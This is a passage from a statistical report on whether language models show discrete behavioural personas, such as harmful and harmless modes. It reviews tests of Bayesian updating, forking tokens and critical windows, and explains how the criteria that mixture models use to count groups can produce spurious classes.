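Commercial models learned from messier data, and researchers have found that they follow the Bayesian account only in part. Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for a later one, averaged over everything it might generate in between. The urn has this property, since the chance that the second answer is harmful is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.2, the same as for the first. If a model lacks it, the model's own output has changed its predictions on average, although that output contains no new information about the world. When Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were tested on artificial data, the property held over short stretches of generated data, but predictions drifted over longer ones.

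Those models are now old, and other tests have had more favorable results. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) concludes that models update roughly as Bayes' theorem requires in simple cases, and that their errors may come more from poor starting assumptions than from faulty updating. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families before any post-training and finds that the larger and more capable ones are more consistent with the theorem.

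The test in *BayesBench* (2026) most closely resembles the urn. It shows a model up to 100 flips of a biased coin and asks it to predict the next one. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the correct chance of heads is (1 + heads) / (2 + flips). This matches the chance of drawing a given color from an urn that starts with one ball of each color and gains a ball of the drawn color after each draw. Small models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while larger models were often overconfident, with predictions too close to 0% or 100%.

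A model that reacts to its own answers with similar overconfidence could develop what look like separate personas from feedback alone. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each draw adds a ball of the drawn color. If the chance of drawing each color is proportional to the square of its count, one color eventually takes every draw. If the colors stand for harmful and harmless answers, some conversations would end in only harmful answers and the rest in only harmless ones, even with no hidden groups at the start and no trait that varies. The order of the answers helps reveal this kind of feedback because the urn is not exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on its order. "Harmful, harmful, harmless" has a probability of 4%, while "harmful, harmless, harmful" has a probability of 5%.

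The newest results depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein classes, exact probabilities for every measurement, and a series of results to update on. Without reasoning, the models soon strayed far from the correct probabilities. With reasoning, the recent models came close to the exact answer in the simple version of the task, but they did so by writing out Bayes' rule and calculating. A model that can do this may not apply the same rule when it picks up the tone of its own earlier replies. The results without reasoning seem the better guide to that behavior, and they suggest that an exact urn or mixture will at best approximate a real conversation.

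### When an outcome becomes settled

Two lines of research locate the points where a text's outcome becomes settled, by repeatedly generating the rest of the text from different places.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, which are single tokens that would lead to a very different outcome if replaced with another likely token. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question once. At each position in that answer, they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and generated 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, which gave them a distribution of answers at every position, and then ran a statistical test for sudden changes in that distribution. The method used about a million tokens per question, so they tested only around 30 questions from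 each of seven tasks.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia" as the 34th token, and nearly all continuations from there gave the final answer as Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. Sometimes the likely answer changed at a less obvious token, such as an opening parenthesis.

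| Task | Share of questions with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Math word problems, multiple choice | 30% |
| Math word problems, open answer | 27% |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% |
| Choosing the ending of a story | 7% |

Where the test found no change, the model was usually confident in one answer throughout, so for most questions in most of these tasks the prompt had already determined the answer. Where a fork does occur, the answers form a finite mixture. The groups are the branches, the weights are the probabilities of the competing tokens, and the hidden variable is a word visible in the transcript. But the groups in this study are rival answers to a single question. Nobody checked whether writing "Mia" would also have changed the model's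 answer to the next question.

The second line of research began with image generators. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, studied the narrow stretches of the generation process in which features of an image, such as its subject, become fixed. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, extended the theory to language models. In their basic experiment, they delete the end of a finished story about a cat and let the model write a new one. The story will still be about a cat if they delete only a little, but it may be about a dog if they delete everything from the first mention of the cat onward.

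Their theorem describes what happens in between. Suppose a model writes stories about cats, dogs and pirates, then rewrites the cat stories after their endings are cut off. If the cut is long enough that the remaining openings look like those of pet stories in general, but short enough that they still look different from the openings of pirate stories, the rewritten stories will be close to a random sample of pet stories, with cats and dogs in their usual proportions. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cat openings are within ε of the pet openings and at least 1 − ε² from the pirate openings, the rewritten stories are within ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2) of the pet stories, where W is the total weight of the pirate stories divided by that of the pet stories. A critical window is the stretch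 of text over which the outcome narrows from pets in general to cats.

The theorem holds for components of any shape, but it takes the groups as given and can't show that a model has any. It also doesn't apply if no cut meets both conditions. In one worked example, a model solves a problem by stepping forward and back. Its strong mode steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ, and its weak mode with probability 0.5 − Δ. The window is then about 1/Δ² steps wide, whatever the length of the text. Halving the difference between the modes makes the window four times as wide, so two similar personas might need a long stretch of conversation to become distinguishable.

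To test the theory, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete five sentences by choosing between two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". Over 10,000 generations, the probability of getting the same choices again jumped exactly where the chosen words appeared. They also cut off answers to reasoning problems at successive points and generated 100 new endings from each. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the same answer rose by more than 50 percentage points from one cut to the next. On a set of competition math problems, 42% of Llama's answers had such a window, compared with 30% for Phi-3 and 17% for Qwen 2.5. Answers with a window were less accurate in every combination of model and benchmark.

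In the sentence experiment, the jump occurs because the text now contains the choice the researchers were measuring. It would occur even in a model with no lasting modes. To test whether an opening has fixed a persona, the analyst has to measure something the opening doesn't contain.

### Branching from a shared opening

The remedy is to cut the conversation early and put new questions to it. The analyst samples an opening from the model, copies it, and asks each copy a different question, then repeats this with many openings. No copy contains another copy's answer. With separate, stateless requests, the answers are therefore independent given the opening:

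P(a₁, …, aₙ | opening) = P(a₁ | opening, question 1) × … × P(aₙ | opening, question n)

If the analyst asks each question in a separate copy of the same opening, the answers are conditionally independent given that opening because of how the data are collected, so the analyst doesn't have to assume this about the model. Each copy must include everything the model would have seen, including hidden reasoning. If the answers to different questions still agree more than chance would allow, something in the opening must be responsible, because the answers could not influence one another.

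We can compare the trait with the beta distribution and the first urn, which are indistinguishable in any record of ordinary conversations. Suppose each opening is a neutral exchange with no scored answer and leads to ten questions.

| Account | Questions asked | No harmful answers in ten | Eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait set by the opening | In one conversation | 36% | 3.2% |
| Trait set by the opening | In ten copies | 36% | 3.2% |
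| Urn | In one conversation | 36% | 3.2% |
| Urn | In ten copies | 11% | under 0.01% |

In the urn example, each copy of the opening is followed by its first scored question, so each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful regardless of the answers in the other copies, and the extreme conversations almost disappear. A real model will probably fall between these two cases. The analyst can estimate how much of the agreement comes from consistency with earlier answers by asking the same questions both within one conversation and in separate copies of the opening, then comparing the results.

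The length of the opening also matters. If the opening already includes a scored answer, the urn's copies will agree with one another too, because they all inherit that answer. Branching at several points is therefore better, because it shows how the spread between openings grows. For the urn, the standard deviation of the chance of harm is zero before the first answer, 10 percentage points after one answer, 14 after three and 18 after ten, and it approaches 20. For a trait set by the opening, it is 20 from the start. A forking token would produce a sudden rise. A later section covers a more direct method, which is to edit the activations the model has stored for its earlier text.

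Putting the same question to several copies also shows how far an opening determines that one answer. But a behavioral mode governs many answers together. If openings differ only in how often they lead to bad medical advice, the model has an unstable habit in one area, and calling it a persona overstates the finding.

Even with the branching design, fitting groups with fixed rates assumes that answers are independent given the persona, while branching only makes them independent given the opening. If a harmful persona behaves worse after some openings than after others, its answers will remain correlated, and an analyst who fits groups with fixed rates may split that persona in two. Branching makes the theorems of the previous section applicable to the distribution of rates across openings, but the analyst still has to determine from the data whether that distribution consists of a few points.

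### Counting independent observations

A study has only as many independent observations of hidden groups as it has distinct openings or conversations. Answers in the same conversation are not independent draws from the model, and neither are copies of the same opening.

For estimating the average rate of harm, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. It divides the total number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per conversation and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. In the beta example, ρ is 0.25, so 1,000 answers from 50 conversations of 20 are equivalent to about 174 independent ones. Making those 50 conversations longer could never raise this number above 200. The limit is stricter for estimating the shape of the mixing distribution, because 50 conversations contain at most 50 values of θ.

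*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (Shigemura, 2025) shows how easily a study can lose track of its unit of analysis. Shigemura gave ChatGPT strings of random characters, had it write short texts, mostly in Japanese, and fed the results into later prompts. He scored each text on three emotional scales. The abstract reports three stable persona modes across 152 cycles of generation, while an appendix pools 7,104 observations from 47 sessions and finds five clusters. The two totals are hard to reconcile, but the larger problem is that the clustering treats linked observations as independent.

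Successive texts in a session resemble each other by design, since each cycle starts from emotional scores that are 85% the previous cycle's and 15% new noise. If the measured scores simply followed that rule, neighboring observations would have a correlation of 0.85, and all 7,104 would estimate the average about as precisely as roughly 580 independent ones, even if sessions did not differ at all. The clustering method accepted any dense group of 15 or more points, so a single session could produce a cluster if its scores stayed similar for long enough. Several clusters also look like stages of a session. The "neutral baseline" is most common in the early cycles and after a breakdown in coherence, and "collapse overshoot" covers the breakdown itself. A session that passes through both has changed over time, which is different from a model entering one of several personas.

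The same appendix also includes a count by session, which is the right unit. At cycle 50, Shigemura classed 18 of the 47 sessions as one persona type, 15 as a second and 11 as a third, and left three undefined. The most common type accounts for 38% of sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 53%. With 7,104 independent observations, the interval would be 37% to 39%. These counts also depend on the assumption that the three types exist. To test whether the noise at the start creates a persona, one could copy each session's opening many times, continue each copy with new questions, and check whether copies of the same opening are more alike than copies of different openings.

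## How the number of groups is chosen

In counting persona types, Shigemura assumes there are three. An analyst who doesn't want to assume the number of groups, K, has to estimate it from the data. Choosing the K that fits best won't work, because a mixture with one more group always fits at least as well. Giving the extra group a weight of zero recovers the smaller mixture. The analyst therefore needs a rule for when an improvement in fit is large enough to justify another group.

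### Why the usual test fails

The standard measure of fit is the log-likelihood ℓ, the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted model. To compare one group with two, an analyst would normally compute

W = 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

and check whether W is larger than chance would produce. This is the likelihood ratio test. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that if the smaller model is true, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. His result requires the smaller model to be a single point in the interior of the larger model's parameter space. A mixture breaks both parts of that condition. Take the two-group mixture

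f(x) = (1 − p) f(x; θ₁) + p f(x; θ₂)

*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains that a two-group model, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and weight p on the second group, reduces to a single group in three ways. If p = 0, the second group is empty and θ₂ can take any value. If p = 1, the first group is empty and θ₁ can take any value. If θ₁ = θ₂, the groups are identical and p can take any value. Infinitely many settings therefore describe the same single group, and many of them lie on the boundary of the allowed range, since p can't go below 0 or above 1.

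If the boundary were the only problem, it would be easy to handle. Suppose the analyst knows both component curves and has to estimate only p. If there is only one group, noise would push the best estimate of p below zero about half the time. Because a weight can't be negative, the estimate and W are both exactly zero in those cases. The rest of the time, W follows the distribution Wilks described. The correct cut-off for a 5% test therefore falls from 3.84 to 2.71.

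The undefined parameters cause a bigger problem. When θ₂ is unknown, the analyst in effect searches all its possible values for the one where a second group would improve the fit most. If there is only one group, any improvement is due to chance, and the largest improvement across many values will tend to be bigger than the improvement at a value chosen in advance. With ten independent values to test, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 40%. In large samples, W behaves like the squared maximum of a random curve over all values of θ₂. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of this result so far, which handles the boundary and the undefined parameters together. But the distribution of the maximum depends on the model, and its cut-offs are often very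 hard to calculate.

In some cases there is no cut-off to calculate. If θ₂ can range without limit, W tends to infinity as data accumulate, even when there is only one group. If normal components can have unequal standard deviations, the likelihood is unbounded at any sample size, because one component can be centered on a single data point while its standard deviation shrinks toward zero. *On a surprising behavior of the likelihood ratio test* (2025) covers a case closer to this report's question, in which the analyst tests one fully specified mixing distribution against every alternative within a bounded range. For normal components that differ only in their means, and for Poisson components, the test statistic converges if the specified distribution is a finite mixture and diverges otherwise. An analyst who started from the hypothesis of a smooth trait would therefore see the statistic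 keep growing as data accumulate, even if that hypothesis were right.

### Scores that charge for extra groups

The most common tools avoid the test altogether. They add a charge for complexity to the misfit, and the analyst picks the K with the lowest total. With m free parameters and N independent observations, the formulas are

AIC = −2ℓ + 2m

BIC = −2ℓ + m ln N

ICL = BIC + 2E, where E = −Σᵢ Σₖ τᵢₖ ln τᵢₖ

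AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is designed to select models that predict well. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates how probable the data are under each model as a whole, and its penalty per parameter exceeds AIC's once N reaches 8. For language models, N is the number of conversations, not the number of answers. ICL, the integrated classification likelihood, adds a penalty for ambiguity based on E, which is calculated from τᵢₖ, the probability that observation i belongs to group k given its data. E is zero when every assignment is certain and grows as the groups overlap.

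The three scores can disagree completely about the same data. Take the continuous trait from the earlier sections, a beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 2.4, and suppose an analyst records five yes/no answers in each of 1,000 conversations. If the frequencies come out exactly as expected, the scores are as follows, measured from the −2ℓ of a perfect fit:

| Groups | Misfit | AIC | BIC | ICL |
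|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 391 | 393 | 398 | 398 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 511 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 977 |

AIC is lowest for three groups, BIC for two and ICL for one, although the model has a smooth trait and no groups. ICL avoids the false groups here, but it can also miss real ones. The best two-group fit has rates of harm of about 8% and 51%. If the model really had two modes with those rates, ICL would still be lowest for one group, because five answers are often too few to tell which mode a conversation is in.

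The number of groups with the lowest BIC also depends on the number of conversations, N. The misfit of a two-group model grows in proportion to N, while the penalty for adding a third group grows only with ln N. With about 1,750 or more conversations, BIC is lowest for three groups.

### Tests with a corrected reference distribution

Other tools keep the statistic W, now comparing K groups with K + 1, and replace the chi-squared distribution. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, from 2001, applies an earlier result by Quang Vuong, under which W is distributed like a weighted sum of squared normal variables:

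W ~ λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + …

The analyst fits both mixtures, builds a matrix from the first and second derivatives of the two log-likelihoods, and uses its eigenvalues as the weights λ. The p-value is the probability that a sum with these weights exceeds the observed W.

Vermunt (2024), in *The Vuong-Lo-Mendell-Rubin Test for Latent Class and Latent Profile Analysis*, found that two popular programs, Mplus and LatentGOLD, build this matrix differently. On one teaching dataset with nine yes/no questions, W was 39 for three classes against two, but Mplus gave a p-value of 0.15 and LatentGOLD gave one below 0.001. Vermunt then simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 observations from four well-separated classes, and tested four classes against five. A valid test at the 5% level would wrongly favor a fifth class in 5% of the datasets. LatentGOLD's median p-value was 0.04, so its test would have favored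 a fifth class in more than half of them. The Mplus test would have done so in somewhere between 10% and 25%. Vermunt also notes criticism that Vuong's conditions don't hold for mixtures, and recommends BIC or the bootstrap test instead.

The bootstrap likelihood ratio test replaces theory with simulation. The analyst fits K and K + 1 groups to the real data and computes W. Next, the analyst generates an artificial dataset of the same size from the fitted K-group mixture, fits both mixtures to it, and computes W again. After B repetitions, the artificial values show how large W tends to be when there are only K groups:

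p-value = (1 + number of artificial values at least as large as the real W) / (B + 1)

This method handles the boundary and the undefined parameters, because both affect the artificial data in the same way as the real data. It takes more computing time, since every repetition requires two new fits. It also does not protect against wrong component shapes, because the artificial data have whatever shape the analyst assumed.

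The main evidence for preferring BIC and the bootstrap test comes from *Deciding on the Number of Classes in Latent Class Analysis* (Nylund, Asparouhov and Muthén, 2007). They simulated samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 observations from populations with a known number of classes, using three types of model. Latent class analysis is a mixture model for questionnaire answers that assumes the answers are independent within each class. Factor mixture models also let members of a class vary along a continuous trait, and growth mixture models group people by how they change over time. BIC was the best of the information criteria, and the bootstrap test was very consistent at identifying the number of classes across all the models. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test is good at detecting real classes that are well separated. When Vermunt reran two of their populations, each with eight questions and four equally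 common classes, both programs rejected a three-class model in virtually every dataset, in line with the earlier result. But with three poorly separated classes, the Mplus version failed to detect the third at least a quarter of the time.

These simulations test whether a tool can count classes that exist and have the assumed form, so they are a weak guide to data that may have no classes. They can still help with study design. Wurpts and Geiser (2014), in *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?*, varied the number of yes/no questions from 4 to 12 and found that more questions, and questions that separate the classes better, generally led to more usable solutions. Someone planning a study of a language model can easily add questions.

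### A probability for each number of groups

A Bayesian analyst treats K as one more unknown and gives each possible value a prior probability. The data then update it:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × P(data | K)

The last factor averages the likelihood over all the weights and component parameters that the prior allows. A mixture with many groups has many settings that fit the data badly. These lower the average, so the calculation penalizes unnecessary groups without a separate term for doing so.

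The output is a probability for each K, which shows more of the uncertainty than a single best value would. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) applied the method to a standard benchmark of measurements from 82 galaxies, starting with every number of components from 1 to 30 equally likely. Five and six components each ended up with a probability of 19%, seven with 15% and four with 14%. Reporting only "five or six groups" would have hidden most of that uncertainty, because those two values together had a probability of just 38%.

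Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that, for almost all parameter values, the posterior probability of the true number of groups tends to 1 as data accumulate, provided the data come from an identifiable finite mixture whose components have the assumed shape. Miller and Harrison rely on this result, but they warn that there is no true number to find when the groups are only a convenience, and that the answer also depends on the prior for the component parameters. A very wide prior on the components' means favors fewer groups, because most of the extra components it allows lie far from any data, so it is not a neutral choice. An analyst can check for this effect by repeating the analysis with different priors.

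Their most serious warning concerns the shape of the components, which analysts rarely know. If the model assumes normal components but the true distribution is not a finite mixture of normals, they expected the estimated number of groups to grow without limit as data accumulate.

### What slightly wrong shapes do

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that this happens. Suppose the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures can approximate it as closely as desired. Under mild conditions, which normal components meet, the probability of every finite number of groups tends to zero:

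P(K = k | data) → 0 as N → ∞, for every k

The probability of any particular number of groups, right or wrong, therefore goes to zero. The theorem requires a prior that allows any number of groups, and it applies no matter how small the error in the component shapes is.

The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, nearly all the probability goes to mixtures very close to the true distribution. Second, no mixture with at most k components can come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a sequence of such mixtures did. If the component parameters stay within bounds, the sequence has a limit that is also a mixture of at most k components. This limit would equal the true distribution, which contradicts the assumption. If some parameters don't stay within bounds, their components become infinitely flat or shrink to spikes, and the mixture can't approach a well-behaved distribution. So for any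 k, mixtures with at most k components stay at least some minimum distance from the true distribution, and their probability goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

The arithmetic is the same as in the BIC example. Let Dₖ be the error per observation of the best mixture with k groups. Dₖ is never zero, but adding groups can make it as small as we like. A larger mixture with a smaller error increases the total log-likelihood by N times the difference per observation, while the penalty for its extra parameters grows only like ln N. For any k, the gain from adding groups therefore exceeds the penalty once N is large enough.

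Setting an upper limit on K doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then typically equals the limit, which the analyst chose before seeing the data.

Cai and colleagues show the effect on samples of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal distributions, the estimate settled on the right number of groups. When each group instead had a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimate kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when 99% of the points came from two normal distributions and 1% came from a Laplace distribution centered elsewhere. Those few points form a small third group, so an estimate of three would have been reasonable, but it didn't settle there. In data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the method found the accepted number of cell types when given 100 cells, and found more types as cells were added.

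Analysts of language models should expect the component shapes they assume to be wrong, partly because judge models may round their scores and a mode's rate of harm may vary. Analysts can also easily collect enough samples for small errors in shape to produce extra groups.

### How much this matters at realistic sample sizes

The theorem describes what happens with unlimited data, which no study has. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, used simulations and gene data to measure the problem in ordinary samples. They compared the method above with the Dirichlet process mixture, a popular alternative that allows infinitely many groups and tends to produce tiny extra ones. When the assumed group shapes were right, the Dirichlet process mixture still found too many groups, but the excess was limited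 and a good summary of the results could often correct it. When the shapes were wrong, both methods could overestimate the number considerably, though Chaumeny and colleagues judged that the results were often still interpretable. Their conclusion is more reassuring for describing data than for deciding whether a model has one persona or two.

Several methods tolerate a small misfit. One merges small extra groups after the analysis. Chaumeny and colleagues note that this method is provably consistent, but needs a theoretical rate, which depends on the model, to decide which groups are too small. Another method lets each group have a flexible shape, for example by making it a small mixture itself. Cai and colleagues point out that nobody had worked out how the estimated number of groups behaves under such models as data accumulate.

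Miller and David Dunson proposed a third approach in 2019, which assumes only that the data are close to the model. In practice, the analyst raises the likelihood to the power α/(α + N), where α expresses how much misfit to tolerate. This caps the effective sample size at α. With α = 500, for example, 10,000 conversations count as 476. In the earlier example, the third group would probably never appear, but the second would remain, because BIC is lower for two groups than for one from about 14 conversations on. Tolerating small errors in shape doesn't prevent a smooth trait from being split in two when two groups approximate it well.

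A simple check is to repeat the analysis on growing subsets of the data, as Cai and colleagues did. If the number of groups keeps rising, it is probably an artifact of the sample size. A stable number is weaker evidence than it seems, since the BIC example gives two groups with anywhere from a few dozen conversations to more than a thousand.

### Six personas from nine models

Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, asked 28 language models how strongly they agreed with 640 statements about society. The statements covered four worldviews: hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. They grouped only nine of the models. They reduced each model's answers to four scores, fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the nine sets of scores, and chose the number of groups with the lowest BIC. They found six personas, including "Disillusioned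 Egalitarian" and "Structured Institutionalist", and concluded that models have coherent worldviews and do not merely fall at different points along ideological spectrums.

The search covered only K = 2 to K = 6, so it could not return K = 1. It returned K = 6, the upper limit. The theorem predicts this result when the assumed shapes are wrong, but nine observations are far too few for the theorem to be the main explanation.

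A bigger problem is that the likelihood has no upper bound for any K from 2 to 6. In four dimensions, a normal component with its own standard deviations and correlations needs at least five points to avoid collapsing. Splitting nine points into two or more groups leaves at least one group with four or fewer, and the likelihood grows without limit as that group's component is squeezed flat onto its points. Software usually prevents this by imposing a minimum spread, but the BIC values then depend heavily on that minimum. With six groups, the mixture as published has 89 free parameters, while the data consist of 36 numbers. Three of the six personas contain a single model.

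The published scores fit a simpler description than six personas, since a single straight line through the four-dimensional space accounts for about 87% of the variation among the nine models. The order of the models along the line is Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5, GLM-4 and InternLM 2.5. The six personas are consecutive stretches of this line: the first two models, the next two, Gemma alone, Phi alone, Qwen with GLM, and InternLM alone. Dividing one continuous trait into six segments would produce this pattern. Nine points can't prove that the trait is continuous, but they give no reason to prefer six types. Because each model contributes only one point, the study also can't show whether any single model has more than one mode.

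### Four classes in a million synthetic personas

Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, had the opposite problem, a very large sample of one million descriptions of fictional Koreans that NVIDIA had generated with AI. They recorded whether each description mentioned each of five uses of digital media (viewing, sharing, gaming, reading and listening), then fitted latent classes to these yes/no indicators.

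Before counting classes, Song and Hong checked how many the data could support. The 32 possible answer patterns supply only 31 free numbers. Six classes need 35 parameters (five rates each, plus five free weights), so they ruled out six. Five classes need 29, which leaves only two free numbers for testing the model, so they used that solution only as a side check. They chose four classes, which is also the largest number for which five different yes/no questions suffice, special cases aside, under the general theorem in the earlier section on repeated answers.

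BIC was lowest for four classes and AIC for five. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test gave p < 0.001 at every step, so it provided no point at which to stop adding classes. Song and Hong had expected this with a million records. They had decided in advance to judge each added class by whether it showed a new combination of media uses, rather than by p-values or sample size alone. The fifth class showed no new combination and mainly split the largest class in two.

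BIC's answer depends on the sample size here too. If the frequencies of the 32 patterns stayed the same and only the number of records changed, the published log-likelihoods imply the following choices:

| Number of records | Classes with the lowest BIC |
|---|---|
| Under about 3,100 | 1 |
| 3,100 to 6,100 | 2 |
| 6,100 to 86,000 | 3 |
| 86,000 to 2.9 million | 4 |
| Over 2.9 million | 5 |

*Model Fit and Comparison in Finite Mixture Models* (2021) observes that none of the usual indices describe how much an added class improves the fit, and proposes measuring this by the percentage improvement in log-likelihood per added parameter. For Song and Hong's data, the improvement is 0.087% for the second class, 0.048% for the third, 0.005% for the fourth and 0.0002% for the fifth, so by this measure even the fourth class adds little.

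ICL would lead to yet another answer, two classes, because the assignments are almost perfectly certain with two classes and much less certain with three or four, so ICL would be lowest for two. The smaller of the two classes holds 41.5% of the records, which is also the share that mention viewing. The two-class solution evidently just sorts the records by that one indicator, so the analyst would learn nothing new from it.

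Song and Hong say that their classes summarize which mentions occur together and don't guarantee that discrete groups exist. Age may explain much of the pattern. Each description comes with an assigned age, and the share that mention any use other than viewing falls from 49% for people under 30 to 2% for those aged 70 and over. The four hidden classes don't fully account for this. They imply that 38% of the oldest group should mention viewing, but only 22% do, so the age given to the generator affects the answers in ways the classes don't capture.

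## How skewed scores produce groups that do not exist

For a given rate, a yes/no answer can have only one distribution, so classes like Song and Hong's don't depend on an assumed curve. But to find groups in harm scores or answer lengths, an analyst has to assume a shape for each group's distribution, and most programs use a normal curve. If the real distribution has a long tail, the best fit will often use a second group to cover the tail. Statisticians call a group that appears in the fitted mixture but doesn't exist in the population a spurious class.

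### How a long tail becomes a second group

A sum of enough normal curves can approximate any smooth distribution. If we cut the area under the distribution into thin vertical strips and replace each strip with a narrow normal curve of the same area, the curves add up to nearly the original shape. A close approximation may take many curves, but when the distribution has one long tail, adding a second curve often gives most of the improvement over a single curve.

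Suppose a model answers one question many times, and the answers contain no distinct groups: the natural logarithm of their length follows a single normal curve. The length then has a lognormal distribution, which is skewed to the right. If the median is 200 words and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, about two-thirds of answers have between 121 and 330 words.

A single normal curve with the same mean (227 words) and standard deviation (121 words) fits these lengths badly at both ends. It implies that 3% of answers have fewer than zero words and that 1 in 1,000 exceeds 600 words, when 14 in 1,000 actually do. Two normal curves fit much better. In the best fit, about 73% of answers average 180 words and the other 27% average 350, with a wider spread. An analyst might well call these a concise mode and a verbose mode. With 1,000 answers, BIC would be about 270 points lower for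 two groups than for one, and it would usually favor two groups with as few as about 40 answers.

If the analyst takes logarithms first, a single normal curve fits perfectly and the verbose mode disappears. But taking logarithms only relabels the scale, which can't change who belongs to a group. If the lengths have the density f(x) = Σ pₖ fₖ(x), then their logarithms y have the density

g(y) = Σ pₖ fₖ(eʸ) eʸ

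The weights pₖ are the same in both formulas. The factor eʸ appears in every term, so it cancels when we calculate the probability that an answer belongs to a given group. Real groups would therefore keep their number, sizes and members on either scale. The fitted groups change because assuming that lengths are normally distributed within each group is different from assuming that their logarithms are.

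An analyst can use BIC to compare the two assumptions if both curves are expressed on the same scale. For 1,000 answers, BIC is about 105 points lower for one lognormal group than for two normal ones. But the analyst has to think of trying the lognormal curve. A program that offers only normal components will compare one normal group with two and report the verbose mode.

### How often the usual criteria go wrong

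In 2003, the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran examined growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how their scores change over repeated measurements. They showed that when scores are not normally distributed, a model with several classes can appear to be the best even though the population has only one group. The estimates within those classes are then largely uninterpretable. Splitting the sample into these classes can also hide a real relationship between a predictor and the scores, or make one appear where none exists.

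Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, used Bauer and Curran's growth model to measure how often skewed scores produce groups that do not exist. Each simulated person had five scores that rose over time, and the starting level and growth rate varied smoothly from person to person. An equivalent study of a language model would score five consecutive answers from each conversation. For each sample size and distribution, the researchers drew 500 samples from this single group, fitted models with one and two classes to each sample, and counted how often each criterion selected two classes.

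They varied the skewness and excess kurtosis of the scores. Skewness measures asymmetry, and excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. Both are zero for a normal curve. The table gives the share of samples in which each criterion wrongly selected two normal classes.

| Skewness and kurtosis | Sample size | AIC | BIC | Lo-Mendell-Rubin test | Bootstrap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 800 | 72% | 3% | 15% | 3% |
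| 0 and 0 | 3,200 | 81% | 0% | 22% | 3% |
| 1 and 2 | 800 | 95% | 15% | 43% | 14% |
| 1 and 2 | 3,200 | 100% | 86% | 87% | 94% |
| 1.6 and 4 | 800 | 100% | 41% | 62% | 41% |
| 1.6 and 4 | 3,200 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

BIC and the bootstrap test, the two tools Vermunt recommends, work well when the scores are normal but are almost always wrong with 3,200 people and moderate skew. The bootstrap test fails because it draws its artificial data from a normal class, which lacks the long tail of the skewed scores. As in the earlier BIC example, larger samples make the problem worse. Researchers can easily collect 3,200 conversations from a language model. The answer lengths in the example above, with a skewness of 1.75 and a kurtosis of 5.9, are also further from normal than any scores in this simulation.

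Guerra-Peña and colleagues report that a 2016 study by Guerra-Peña and Douglas Steinley found the criteria could also indicate groups that do not exist when only the predictors were skewed or heavy-tailed. In that study, the bootstrap test did better than the other likelihood ratio tests, but its error rate was at least 5% even with normal scores. The error rate rose with the sample size and was higher for symmetric scores with heavy tails.

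Bengt Muthén replied to Bauer and Curran in the same journal issue. He discussed new statistical tests for the number of classes and proposed principles for checking classes against substantive evidence. In his example, poor progress in math from grade 7 to grade 10 predicted which students dropped out of high school. The results in the table above give little reason to rely on the tests. The substantive check is more useful, but a spurious class can pass it. Suppose the number of factual errors in an answer is proportional to its length. Answers in the supposed verbose mode would then contain nearly twice as many errors on average as those in the concise mode, although neither mode exists. A stricter check is whether group membership still helps predict errors after accounting for answer length.

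*Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports that spurious classes tend to be very small, and uses simulations to investigate whether researchers can tell them from real small classes. For language models, size would be a poor guide to whether a group is real. The spurious verbose mode contains 27% of answers, while a real harmful mode may be rare, so an analyst who discarded every small group could discard the one that matters most. Scores on new questions are more informative. If a small group consists of conversations that scored high by chance, its scores on new questions will fall back toward the average. If they stay high, the conversations differ in some lasting way, although the difference could still be a matter of degree.

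### What more flexible components cost

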